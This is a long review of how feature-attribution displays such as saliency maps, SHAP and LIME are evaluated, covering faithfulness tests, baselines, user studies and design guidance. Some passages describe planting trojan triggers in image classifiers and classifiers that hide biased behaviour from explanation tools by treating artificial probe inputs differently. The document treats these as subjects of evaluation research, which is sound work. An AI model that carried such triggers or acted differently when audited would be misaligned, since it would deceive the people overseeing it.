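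Recent papers treat the test as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls it necessary but not sufficient, and *GeoXplain* (2026), whose weather maps passed it, warns that passing does not establish scientific validity. Nobody in this dispute defends a method whose output doesn't depend on the model, but given Yona and Greenfeld's results, a developer should probably repeat a failed test on another task before discarding the method.

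### How the baseline shapes a map

An attribution method can respond to the model and still leave out the most important part of an image. Integrated Gradients scales each pixel's score by its difference from the baseline, so a black baseline gives black pixels no score. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows a map for a photograph of a killer whale that fails to highlight the black parts of the animal. A white baseline would give no score to pure white patches.

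The same problem occurs with tabular data. The article gives the example of a hypothetical medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading and the baseline are both zero, blood sugar gets no score, although a reading of zero would be fatal. The model treats the baseline's zero as a measurement, even if it was meant as a neutral way to represent a missing value.

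The article compares several alternatives, and each has a weakness of its own.

| Baseline | Weakness |
|---|---|
| One colour throughout | Gives no score to pixels of that colour |
| The colour farthest from each pixel's own | Still contains a lot of information about the image |
| A blurred copy of the image | Favours fine detail over smooth areas |
| Random noise | Gives little or no score to pixels that happen to match the noise |
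| Average over many random images | Someone still has to choose how to generate them |

Averaging over many baselines seems the safest of these for photographs, because it excludes no colour in advance. The resulting map still isn't neutral, since each way of generating the baseline images implies a different idea of what a missing pixel looks like. Readers can't infer the baseline from the map's colours, so printing it beside the map would help. A caption such as "compared with a black image" would at least warn viewers against concluding that the whale's black skin was irrelevant.

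### Deleting and inserting pixels

Perturbation tests keep the model fixed and change the image. In a deletion test, software removes the highest-scoring pixels first, a few at a time, and records the model's output after each step. If the scores are faithful, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so the output should rise quickly. Researchers usually summarise each test by the area under the output curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

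Pixel-removal tests have the advantage of measuring the model's behaviour instead of a person's opinion of the map. But the software has to replace each removed pixel with something, such as black, a blurred patch or noise, so these tests need a baseline too.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) shows that the choice of baseline can decide which attribution method scores best, even for a linear model. For example, a model might output 5a + b, with a = 1 and b = 10. The gradient ranks a first because a's weight is 5 and b's is 1. Multiplying the gradient by the input ranks b first because b contributes 10 to the output and a contributes 5.

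If the test replaces features with zero, deleting b first takes the output from 15 to 5 and then to 0, while deleting a first takes it from 15 to 10 and then to 0. The gradient multiplied by the input scores better on this test because it ranks b first. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, averaging 0.5, the noise changes the output by 2.5 on average when added to a but by only 0.5 when added to b. The gradient alone then scores better because it ranks a first.

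Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models, which attribution methods score best on a deletion test depends on how the test alters features. When it replaces them with zero, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients are among the methods with the best possible score. When it adds noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad are best. Both rankings are valid, but neither test is a general measure of faithfulness. Replacing a feature with zero measures its contribution, while adding noise measures the model's sensitivity to it.

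The same instability appeared in tests of a real image classifier, ResNet50, with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The ranking of methods by deletion score changed considerably depending on what replaced the deleted pixels, so a research team could make its own method look good by choosing a favourable replacement, perhaps without realising it.

Insertion gave more stable rankings than deletion across 11 replacements because about 80% of its score accumulated while the pictures were still unlike anything in the training data. Deletion accumulated 80% of its score while the pictures were still fairly normal. The insertion test may therefore reward methods that quickly make the picture look normal, whether or not they identify what the model used in the original photograph.

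None of the replacements tested both removed information and kept the picture realistic. Most of the completely blanked-out images even led the model to predict some class with confidence. The proposed solution is to generate a special image for each model that leaves the features in its second-to-last layer at zero. This reduces the trade-off but doesn't eliminate it. Until researchers agree on a replacement, a claim that one method is more faithful than another deserves much more confidence if it holds for several replacements.

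### Models with a planted answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a model whose outputs they can already explain. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted faults called trojans in image classifiers. In 1 of every 3,000 training images, they inserted a small patch and changed the label. After training, a smiley emoji anywhere in a photograph caused the classifier to label it "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.

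A faithful map of such a photograph should highlight the emoji. Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods from Captum on two networks, using 100 photographs with patches. They made a reference picture with a value of 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and correlated it with each map pixel by pixel. They also correlated it with the output of an edge detector, as a minimum standard.

Only occlusion, which covers one area of the image at a time and records how much the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including the gradient and LIME, did modestly better than the edge detector on average. The remaining ten, including Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, did not. This is a poor result because the task assumes the developer already has images containing the fault, and finding them may be the hardest part in practice.

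However, the measure is strict. A map that highlights only the emoji's mouth would correlate poorly with the full square, yet most people would understand it. Attribution scores could also be negative, so a map with mixed signs inside the patch would have a lower correlation even if all the strong scores were there. That may partly explain why the later backdoor benchmark, mentioned earlier, got better results from gradient-based methods with absolute values. Occlusion produces solid blocks, which suit a square patch. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion struggles with very small or large features and with sets of features, so it might not find other faults.

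Casper and colleagues also warn that clipping made some of their map images misleading, so the correlations show the result more reliably.

Planted triggers may also be unusually easy to explain. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) compared four ways of planting them, all of which worked more than 99% of the time. In two, the trigger alone was enough to produce the model's decision, while in the other two its effect depended heavily on the rest of the image. A decision about an ordinary photograph can involve both features that are sufficient alone and features that matter only in combination. Most benchmarks use triggers that are sufficient alone, so a good score doesn't show that a method can explain decisions that depend on how several features combine.

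### Changing the map but not the prediction

An attribution map can also change when the model's behaviour does not. *Unifying VXAI* describes a test by Kindermans and colleagues that shifts every input by a constant and adjusts the model to compensate, so its outputs stay the same. For example, a model that outputs 2x + 1 gives 3 when x is 1. Adding 3 to every input and changing the model to 2x − 5 makes this input 4 and keeps the output at 3, but the gradient times the input rises from 2 to 8. Integrated Gradients with a baseline fixed at zero would change in the same way.

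Someone could deliberately exploit such weaknesses. LIME and SHAP query a model with altered inputs that may look artificial, and *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) cites earlier work on classifiers that hid biased behaviour by treating such inputs differently. For example, a dishonest lender's software could reject real applicants because of their sex but apply a harmless rule to any application that looked artificial. The bar chart might then give sex a score near zero. An auditor would do better to compare the decisions for realistic pairs of applicants than to rely on the chart.

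### Measuring plausibility and faithfulness together

In explanation-guided training, developers mark the part of each training image that the model should use, then train the model partly to make its attribution maps match the marked areas. They hope the model will learn to rely on the right evidence. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether it does.

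Researchers made pictures of clothing on unrelated backgrounds and added a shortcut that predicted the type of clothing in up to 95% of the training images. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background or a tint over the whole picture. They then tested the models on images in which the shortcut was random, so a model that relied on it would do badly. They measured plausibility as the share of the attribution that fell on the clothing, and faithfulness with a perturbation test that replaced pixels with an average value.

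| What the training changed | Accuracy with a random shortcut | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| The attribution map | Average gain of at most 1.6 points | Average gain of up to 14 points |
| The images themselves | Average gain of up to 4.8 points | Smaller, less consistent gains |

Training the model on the maps improved the maps more than it improved the model's decisions. The decisions improved more when Dembinsky and colleagues also trained the model on pictures that showed only the clothing, so it could not use a square in the corner. This worked less well for the tint because it covered the clothing too.

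Neither approach reliably increased faithfulness. When the square predicted the label 95% of the time, combining the approaches made the model more accurate and less dependent on the square. The attributions also moved towards the clothing, but faithfulness fell for several attribution methods. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps had shifted towards the clothing more than the model's reliance had. An untreated model's map could be more faithful because it highlighted the square, which that model relied on.

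Plausibility improved most for gradient-based maps, which resemble the kind used in training, and less for occlusion, LIME and SHAP. Developers who train a model this way should therefore check it with an unrelated attribution method, preferably on images that lack the shortcut. The study used simple artificial pictures, and its measure of faithfulness, like others of its kind, depends on what replaces the removed parts of the image, although a second type of perturbation led to similar conclusions. The drop in faithfulness is therefore less certain than the finding that a better map does not necessarily mean a better decision.

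Delaunay found a smaller gap in text. The study covers language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing a reply. For 60 sentence pairs, the model judged how one sentence related to the other, and at least two of three people had highlighted each reference word. Another 40 texts described emergency patients and contained planted clinical clues. If a text had five reference words, Delaunay checked how many of the five highest-scoring words were among them or, in the patient texts, were in the sentences containing the clues.

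The table gives results for one small model and includes only its correct answers. Leave-one-out deletes one word at a time and records the drop in probability, while LIME and SHAP delete many combinations of words.

| Method | Match with people's highlights | Match with clinical clues |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 59.1% | 55.1% |
| LIME | 57.5% | 50.0% |
| SHAP | 56.5% | 48.3% |
| Random words | 21.6% | 32.5% |

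Leave-one-out was the most plausible of the three methods, meaning that it agreed most with people, but it was also the least faithful. When Delaunay deleted each method's top words together, the words chosen by LIME and SHAP reduced the model's probability more than those chosen by leave-one-out, and the difference between SHAP and leave-one-out was highly significant. The differences in plausibility are only a few points on a small sample, so they are weak evidence that leave-one-out generally looks more convincing, though the ordering did hold when Delaunay asked the model the question in yes-or-no form.

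Leave-one-out fails when several words provide the same evidence. One patient had sudden facial droop and slurred speech, and a larger model gave a 98.7% probability that the case needed immediate care. Deleting any one word changed that probability by less than a percentage point, because the other signs of a stroke remained. Leave-one-out's top five words therefore included "glasses" and "insistence", while SHAP's included "slurred", "sudden" and "droop".

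Delaunay also tried calculating SHAP values in log-odds, which still change noticeably when a probability is close to 100%. This did not consistently help on ordinary text. In another test, with planted rules, using log-odds was better for detecting that either of two code words was enough to trigger an answer, but worse for detecting that the model needed both.

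## Whether displays help people predict, check and correct models

A faithful display may still be of little use to its reader. Researchers test usefulness by giving people a task with a right answer, such as predicting a model's output or spotting its mistakes, and measuring how well they do. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these objective measures from subjective measures, which are ratings of trust or satisfaction, and from mathematical metrics, such as perturbation tests, which need no human participants. Objective tests are slow and expensive, so researchers would benefit if ratings or metrics could predict their results.

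### Predicting what a classifier will do

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, participants saw 12 similar images with the network's results: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half the participants also saw a saliency map beside each example. Nobody saw a map of the photograph they were making a prediction about, because it could have revealed the answer.

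People with maps predicted 60.7% of the network's results correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra photograph out of 14. The network reported an animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%. The examples had a similar mix, but few participants seem to have used this pattern.

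Most people expected the network to be right. Across both groups, they predicted 79.4% of its correct detections but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. People with maps appear to have done slightly better on these errors, but still predicted only 49.2% of false alarms and 43.8% of misses. Maps are least informative about misses, because there is usually little evidence to highlight when a network fails to detect something.

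The maps had a clearer effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. Among people who saw maps, 83.9% of the listed features were things a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or a saddle. Among people who didn't, the share was 54.6%, and they mentioned the background or colour more often. The maps may therefore have drawn attention away from causes such as poor lighting, which a saliency map can't mark because they have no particular location. To predict the network's output for a new photograph, people would also need to know how much its score would fall if, for example, grass hid the legs, and they can't work that out just from knowing that legs matter.

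The task changes if people can see the attributions for the case they are predicting, because the sum of those attributions already indicates the model's decision. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud as they predicted a model's decisions, for example about the quality of a wine. Those who saw signed attribution bars all eventually added the bars, or just the largest ones, and chose the side with the higher total. This is the right way to read the chart, but it takes no knowledge of the model.

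Students who saw only positive scores used three strategies. Some recalled earlier wines with similar values for the most important features. Others guessed from memory which way each feature pushed the prediction, then added up the bars. A few ignored the wine's values and looked for patterns in the bars alone, such as predicting one label whenever vinegar taint had a longer bar than alcohol. Bin Rawshan and colleagues consider this last strategy flawed because a feature's importance depends on its value. The display left out the direction of each effect, so students had to guess it, which is another reason to keep the signs.

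### Three kinds of measure, three different winners

Kares and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME on all three families of measures, with 166 graduates in information and communication technology. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three photographs of one kind of object, with maps from one method. They estimated how often the network classified such photographs correctly, then predicted which of six more it would get right.

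| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Best score on mathematical metrics | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

The ratings did not differ significantly between methods. On the tasks, Grad-CAM was significantly better than both other methods for estimating accuracy, and better than LIME for predicting individual results. Guided Backpropagation scored best on most of the metrics, even though its maps had barely changed in the randomisation tests by Adebayo and colleagues. The choice of method would therefore depend on whether it was based on ratings, task performance or metrics.

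Better scores on some metrics even went with worse estimates. In the Grad-CAM and LIME groups, people made better estimates for classes whose maps were less stable under small changes to the image, although stability is supposed to be desirable. Deletion scores and overlap with the object were more promising, but each predicted performance for only two of the three methods. One or two unusual classes could have produced these associations, because the study covered only 12 classes and its analysis adjusted for differences between participants but not between classes.

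Grad-CAM's advantage may also come partly from how the researchers drew the maps. The photograph was clearly visible behind the Grad-CAM maps, faint behind the LIME maps and absent behind the Guided Backpropagation maps, although every group also saw the original photograph above each map. Nobody did the task without maps, so the study can't show whether any of the three methods helped, only how they ranked against each other.

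### Diagnosing disease with a heatmap

In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) measured how well ten ophthalmologists graded diabetic retinopathy in 1,796 retinal photographs. The doctors worked with no assistance, with a chart of the model's predicted grades, or with both the chart and a heatmap. In the table, sensitivity is the share of moderate or worse cases that the doctors identified, and specificity is the share of other cases that they correctly ruled out.

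| Assistance | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Predicted grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Predicted grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the predicted grades. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 photographs showed moderate or worse disease, the grades would help doctors identify about eight more cases. Adding the heatmap would help them identify one more but also cause about five more false alarms. The differences between grades alone and grades with the heatmap are well within the margins of error.

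*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), a slightly different abstract of the study, also reports how the model did alone. On photographs showing disease, it gave the exact grade on a five-level scale 57.5% of the time. Doctors averaged 47.5% alone, 56.9% with the predicted grades and 61.5% with both the grades and the heatmap. The last average was the highest, but the error margins of about 5.5 points overlap. Heatmaps helped most when the model was uncertain, the image was poor or doctors often missed the relevant sign, such as scars from laser treatment.

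However, Sayres and colleagues found that grades plus heatmaps reduced accuracy for patients without the disease (p = 0.006). One possible reason is that a heatmap scaled separately for each image always has a bright spot, even on a healthy retina. If so, using a shared scale or hiding the heatmap when the predicted grade is "no disease" might keep most of the benefit, but this would need testing.

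### Separating the answer from its explanation

An AI system's answer can improve people's decisions even if its explanation adds nothing. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects by showing the answer before the explanation. For each of up to 16 visual puzzles, 27 people chose an answer, could revise it after seeing the AI's answer, and could revise it again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either an occlusion heatmap or a written rationale from a language model.

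| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve accuracy further. However, the explanation always came last, and people who have just revised their own answer may be reluctant to revise it again, so the order may have hidden some of the explanation's effect on accuracy.

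In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning 100 people to five separate groups. They chose puzzles so that the AI was right on exactly six out of ten. People working without the AI scored 24.6%. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a heatmap, a written rationale or the AI's probabilities. They scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, and did not differ significantly from one another. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the added information, but the average person with AI help did no better than the AI alone.

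Logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, produced a different result. The AI was again right 60% of the time. People scored 48.5% when they saw only its answer, 55.5% when they also saw an explanation by a human expert, and 72.5% when the explanation came from a language model.

A person's score combines how often they accept the AI's right answers and how often they replace its wrong answers with the right one. With the language model's explanations, people accepted 89.2% of the right answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones, for a score of 0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5 = 72.5%. When they saw only the AI's answer, they accepted 62.5% of the right answers and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones.

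Explanations probably worked better on the LSAT questions because readers could check each step of a verbal argument against the question. A heatmap over a visual puzzle shows where the evidence is but not the rule that connects the shapes. Even in the best LSAT group, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

A display can help people accept more right answers but also make them accept more wrong ones, and an average score can hide this. Nguyen and colleagues measured the two effects separately in their test of highlighted facts. They took 120 highlighted language-model answers, half of them wrong, and made a second version of each without highlights. Each of the 63 participants judged ten answers, either all with highlights or all without, and had up to two minutes per question.

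| Version | Average time | Right answers judged correctly | Wrong answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| With highlights | 47 seconds | 84.5% | 54.8% |
| Without highlights | 62 seconds | 78.8% | 72.2% |

The highlights raise people's accuracy by 5.7 points when the model is right and lower it by 17.4 points when the model is wrong, so they improve overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. For a model that is right 90% of the time, they would raise overall accuracy from about 78% to 82%, but people would accept about 45 of every 100 wrong answers instead of 28. The highlights would therefore be a poor choice in any setting where accepting an error is much worse than double-checking a right answer.

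In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared written explanations with links to sources. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, along with prepared answers from a fictional AI system, and recorded how often people agreed with the system.

| Added to the AI's answer | Agreement with right answers | Agreement with wrong answers |
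|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased people's agreement with both right and wrong answers from the system, but more so with right ones. Source links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. People were more inclined to accept wrong answers from the start because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong.

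The links worked even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. Kim and colleagues found that the linked sources were relevant and generally accurate, and the links would probably have worked less well with bad sources. They were also ordinary citations, so the benefit may not extend to source attributions like ContextCite's, which could highlight a misleading passage because the model used it.

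Some explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 questions had inconsistent explanations, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. But the result suggests that making an explanation more consistent can remove clues that help readers catch a mistake.

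Similarly, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that participants relied on the AI more when it gave explanations, and that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Their accuracy did not change meaningfully. Because this analysis was exploratory, it is more useful as support for the other two experiments than as evidence on its own.

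### Explanations that models write themselves

A language model's self-explanation is more generated text, without the attribution scores that highlighted words or a heatmap display. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that such text is usually plausible but of questionable faithfulness, because the model has no access to a record of how it reached its answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer.

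The usual tests of faithfulness are also hard to apply to self-explanations. If a model explains that a review is negative because of the word "dreadful", a researcher can delete the word and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model may have relied on something else, or it may have recognised the review from its training. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that people treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate. That fits the LSAT result, where the explanations were useful because readers could check the logic, whether or not it matched the model's processing.

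Developers also use AI models to judge other models' answers, and plausible explanations can mislead these judges too. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models questions about images, each with a proposed answer. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers without an explanation, but only 29.7% with a short justification. They also rejected fewer right answers (12.6% instead of 23.3%), so their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. This is strong evidence that the judges became more lenient, but it doesn't show how people would react.

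The experiment's controls still make it a useful model for research with people. Generic text made the judges slightly stricter, and explanations taken from other questions made them much stricter, so the leniency depended on text that supported the particular answer. The effect was not universal even among AI judges, since two of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with justifications than without.

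### Finding faults in a model

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested whether saliency maps help people with machine-learning experience compare and debug image classifiers. They trained two networks to detect buses and trains, but gave one faulty data in which the positive examples were cars, vans and trucks. Participants studied 32 examples with both networks' predictions, then chose which network would do better on new images and in various uses.

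In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring a rectangle in an image would change a network's answer. The rectangle covered 60% of the image's width and height, or 36% of its area.

The researchers divided the 43 participants among seven conditions. One had no maps, and the others had SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or "oracle" maps, either on the examples alone or on the test images as well. The researchers drew the oracle maps themselves, using simple rules. In the first task, these maps highlighted a vehicle if the network reported a bus or train and another object if it did not. Differences between the two networks' maps therefore revealed the right answer. If people couldn't use these maps, they were unlikely to do better with real ones.

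| Maps | Choosing a network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the maps made a significant difference after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, and that includes SmoothGrad, which had a 12-point gain on the examples. With about six people per condition, the study could easily have missed a useful improvement. The reported margins of around 10 points also match what you would get if every answer were independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

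The oracle result is more informative than the comparison between methods. Participants who were shown the answer were still wrong about a quarter of the time, and their interpretations of the maps varied widely. They needed to know what a highlighted object meant, which a heatmap does not show. A legend or some training might have helped more than a better attribution method.

The maps also affected what people noticed. In the first task, 41.7% of those with oracle maps mentioned that one network confused cars with buses or trains, compared with 16.7% of those without maps and 12.5% of those with real ones. In the blur task, most people without maps noticed that blurring never changed the network's answer if it had not detected a bus or train in the original image. Only 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM described this simple rule. Some instead offered elaborate theories about the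 angle of the vehicle or streaks of similar colour.

These theories show how a map can give even people with technical training misplaced confidence in an explanation of the model. Okeson and colleagues raised a similar concern about data scientists. The wolf and husky study by Ribeiro and colleagues was more encouraging, but the model it used had one obvious fault.

### Ratings and control conditions

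Trust and satisfaction ratings can't replace these tests because a display can change one without changing the other. Kim and colleagues asked people to rate the quality of the justification from 1 to 7. Without source links, adding an explanation raised the average from 2.58 to 5.52 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones. A company that looked only at these ratings would see a large improvement and miss that people were accepting more mistakes.

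Ratings sometimes match performance. In the LSAT experiment, the language model's explanations had both the highest ratings and the best results. But it took measuring accuracy to show this, and in the loan surveys described earlier, people who better understood a biased model trusted it less. Ratings are still worth collecting, since people may ignore a helpful display they dislike.

To find out what a display contributes, researchers need several comparisons:

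| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| People alone and people with the AI's answer | The value of the answer |
| The answer alone and the answer with a display | The value of adding the display |
| Real highlights and random ones | The value of the attribution scores |
| The same scores drawn in two ways | The effect of the drawing |
| People with the display and the AI alone | Whether human involvement improves the result |

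In prediction tasks, researchers also have to keep the display from revealing the model's answer. Im and colleagues give the example of a map that highlights the top half of an image whenever a model detects a bird and the bottom half whenever it does not. People could learn this code and predict the model's output perfectly without knowing anything about how it recognises birds. Showing maps only on the training examples avoids the problem, but it makes the task harder and less like everyday use, where people normally see the explanation alongside the case.

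Few studies include random highlights as a control, but including them can change how researchers interpret a result. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to identify deceptive reviews with a model's help. Highlighted words increased people's trust in the model's predictions even when software chose the words at random. Researchers who compared real highlights only with plain text would have credited that increase to the attributions.

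## Published design guidance and the evidence behind it

Several research groups, a large technology company and a UK regulator have published advice on explaining AI to its users. Most of it covers explanations of every kind, so it offers mainly general principles rather than guidance on specific choices such as where to clip a heatmap. The guides also differ in how their recommendations were developed, which affects how much weight the advice deserves.

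### Where the advice comes from

Chromik and Butz (2021), in *Human-XAI Interaction*, reviewed 91 publications on explanation interfaces, the parts of an explainable system that users see and operate. They combined recurring recommendations into four design principles: add plain-language reasons to charts, let users ask for more after a first explanation, offer more than one kind of explanation, and adapt to the user's knowledge and situation. None of the interfaces they reviewed followed all four, so the review can't show how well the principles work together.

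In *Explanation User Interfaces*, Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025) reviewed 146 papers, 90 of which offered design guidelines or frameworks. They advise designers to fit explanations to users' mental models (their ideas of how the system works), let users explore, show how certain the model is, and provide both overviews and details. Their selection criteria required a user study in each paper, but a study that finds a whole interface useful does not test every recommendation its designers make. The studies also measured trust more often than task performance (33 times compared with 14). The review is therefore better evidence of what users like than of what helps them judge a model.

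Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook* (2019), written for product managers and user experience designers, recommends partial explanations in its chapter *Explainability + Trust*. These cover only what affects a user's trust or decision, with further detail for those who want it. Its exception is software that helps governments sentence criminals, which would be expected to disclose enough for an outsider to replicate the results. The guidebook draws on academic research and dozens of Google's own user studies, but the details of those studies are proprietary, so outsiders cannot check which recommendations they support.

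The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote *Explaining decisions made with AI* with The Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute. The guidance tells organisations how to explain decisions to the people affected. According to ITPro's *Businesses blame lack of resources for not explaining AI decisions*, the two bodies held roundtables with industry and "citizen juries" with members of the public. These are reasonable ways to find out what people want to know, but they can't show whether someone will read a bar chart correctly. ICO's *Task 6*, the page on presentation, suggests simple graphs and diagrams alongside text and leaves the drawing to specialist designers.

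The ICO has been reviewing this guidance since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. It published separate draft guidance on automated decisions on 31 March 2026, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton reports in *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026).

*Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives developers five criteria for choosing an explanation method for a medical task, based on doctors' requirements and earlier technical research on evaluation. Doctors should understand the form of the explanation and find it clinically relevant. The method should be truthful to the model and run fast enough to use, and the plausibility of its explanations should help doctors judge the quality of the prediction.

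Jin and colleagues then applied the criteria to 16 common heatmap methods, and all 16 failed on both truthfulness and informative plausibility. Their guidance is unusually useful because a developer can use it to reject a display, whereas almost any heatmap could meet a recommendation to be "user-centred".

Sundararajan and colleagues still give the most specific advice on drawing heatmaps. They base their four principles on established design theory, an analysis of example images and the preferences of five ophthalmologists.

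### Recommendations and test results

The table groups the main recommendations by design choice and compares them with the experiments described so far.

| Choice | Recommendation | Recommended by | Experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and legends | Name the class and its score | Sundararajan and colleagues | Not tested separately |
| Sign | Colour positive and negative scores differently | Sundararajan and colleagues | Supported for charts, where readers without signs had to guess the direction of effects |
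| Scale | Clip the highest scores | Sundararajan and colleagues | Contradicted at one setting, which eye specialists liked less than no clipping |
| Amount of detail | Start with the essentials | Google PAIR, ICO | Partly supported, since complex displays took longer to read and often helped no more |
| Chart type | Use simple graphs | ICO | Supported for tabular data, where bars did at least as well as waterfall and force plots |
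| Interaction | Let users explore | Chromik and Butz, Cappuccio and colleagues | Mixed, with gains in comprehension from some controls and little preference for others |
| Words with pictures | Add reasons in plain language | Chromik and Butz, ICO | Mixed, since text is easier to follow but can make wrong answers convincing |
| Limits | Warn users about what the system lacks | Google PAIR | Not tested for attribution displays |

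Some of the untested advice hardly needs an experiment. For example, it is sensible to print the name of the class a heatmap explains, because readers can't interpret the heatmap without knowing the class. An experiment would be more useful for choosing between formats, such as whether to explain the colours with a numbered colour bar or a sentence.

For some tasks, the case for adding text is stronger than the table shows. In their review, Chromik and Butz describe a chess program by Das and colleagues that gave players feedback on their intended moves. Players improved when the program both highlighted parts of the board and explained its reasons in text, but not when they saw the highlights alone. Chromik and Butz also cite Eiband and colleagues, who found that even empty explanations could make people feel they understood a system. Researchers who test a written explanation should therefore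 compare it with text of the same length that contains no information, much as random highlights serve as a control for real ones.

Google PAIR rightly advises designers to be specific when they warn users about a system's limits. In its example, a running app recommends a route after dark. "Be careful on your evening run" is a poor warning. It is better to say that the recommendations don't include data on street lights, so that runners know what to check for themselves. Similarly, a warning on a saliency map might read "this method cannot highlight black areas" instead of "explanations may be inaccurate".

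*Transferable XAI* (2026) addresses limits more directly. While people are learning to use its explanations, the interface shows the percentage error between the explanation's prediction and the model's. For example, if a simple formula predicts a score of 34 and the model's score is 40, users see an error of 15%. This measure suits explanations that approximate the model, such as LIME's. It would reveal little about Integrated Gradients, whose scores add up to the right total by design, even when the method divides that total badly among the features.

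The guidebook is weaker on how to evaluate a display. It rightly tells teams to test whether showing the model's confidence helps users, and suggests that people probably wouldn't act differently at 85.8% than at 87%. But its sample questions are about how much users trust a recommendation, how satisfied they are with its explanation and what would increase their trust. In the experiments on written explanations by Kim and colleagues, people gave more favorable answers to questions like these even as they accepted more mistakes. To follow the guidebook's general advice to help users calibrate their trust, a team would also have to show users some wrong recommendations and count how many they accept.

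### Interactive controls

*X-SYS* (2026), a technical design for explanation systems, defines an explanation as interactive if users' actions can change which model or explanation they see, compare or test. Editing the input meets this definition because the software has to run the model again and compute new scores. A clipping slider barely does, since it redraws the same scores. An interface should make clear whether it is redrawing existing scores or computing new ones. Otherwise, a user who drags a clipping slider and sees a red patch disappear could think the model's output has changed.

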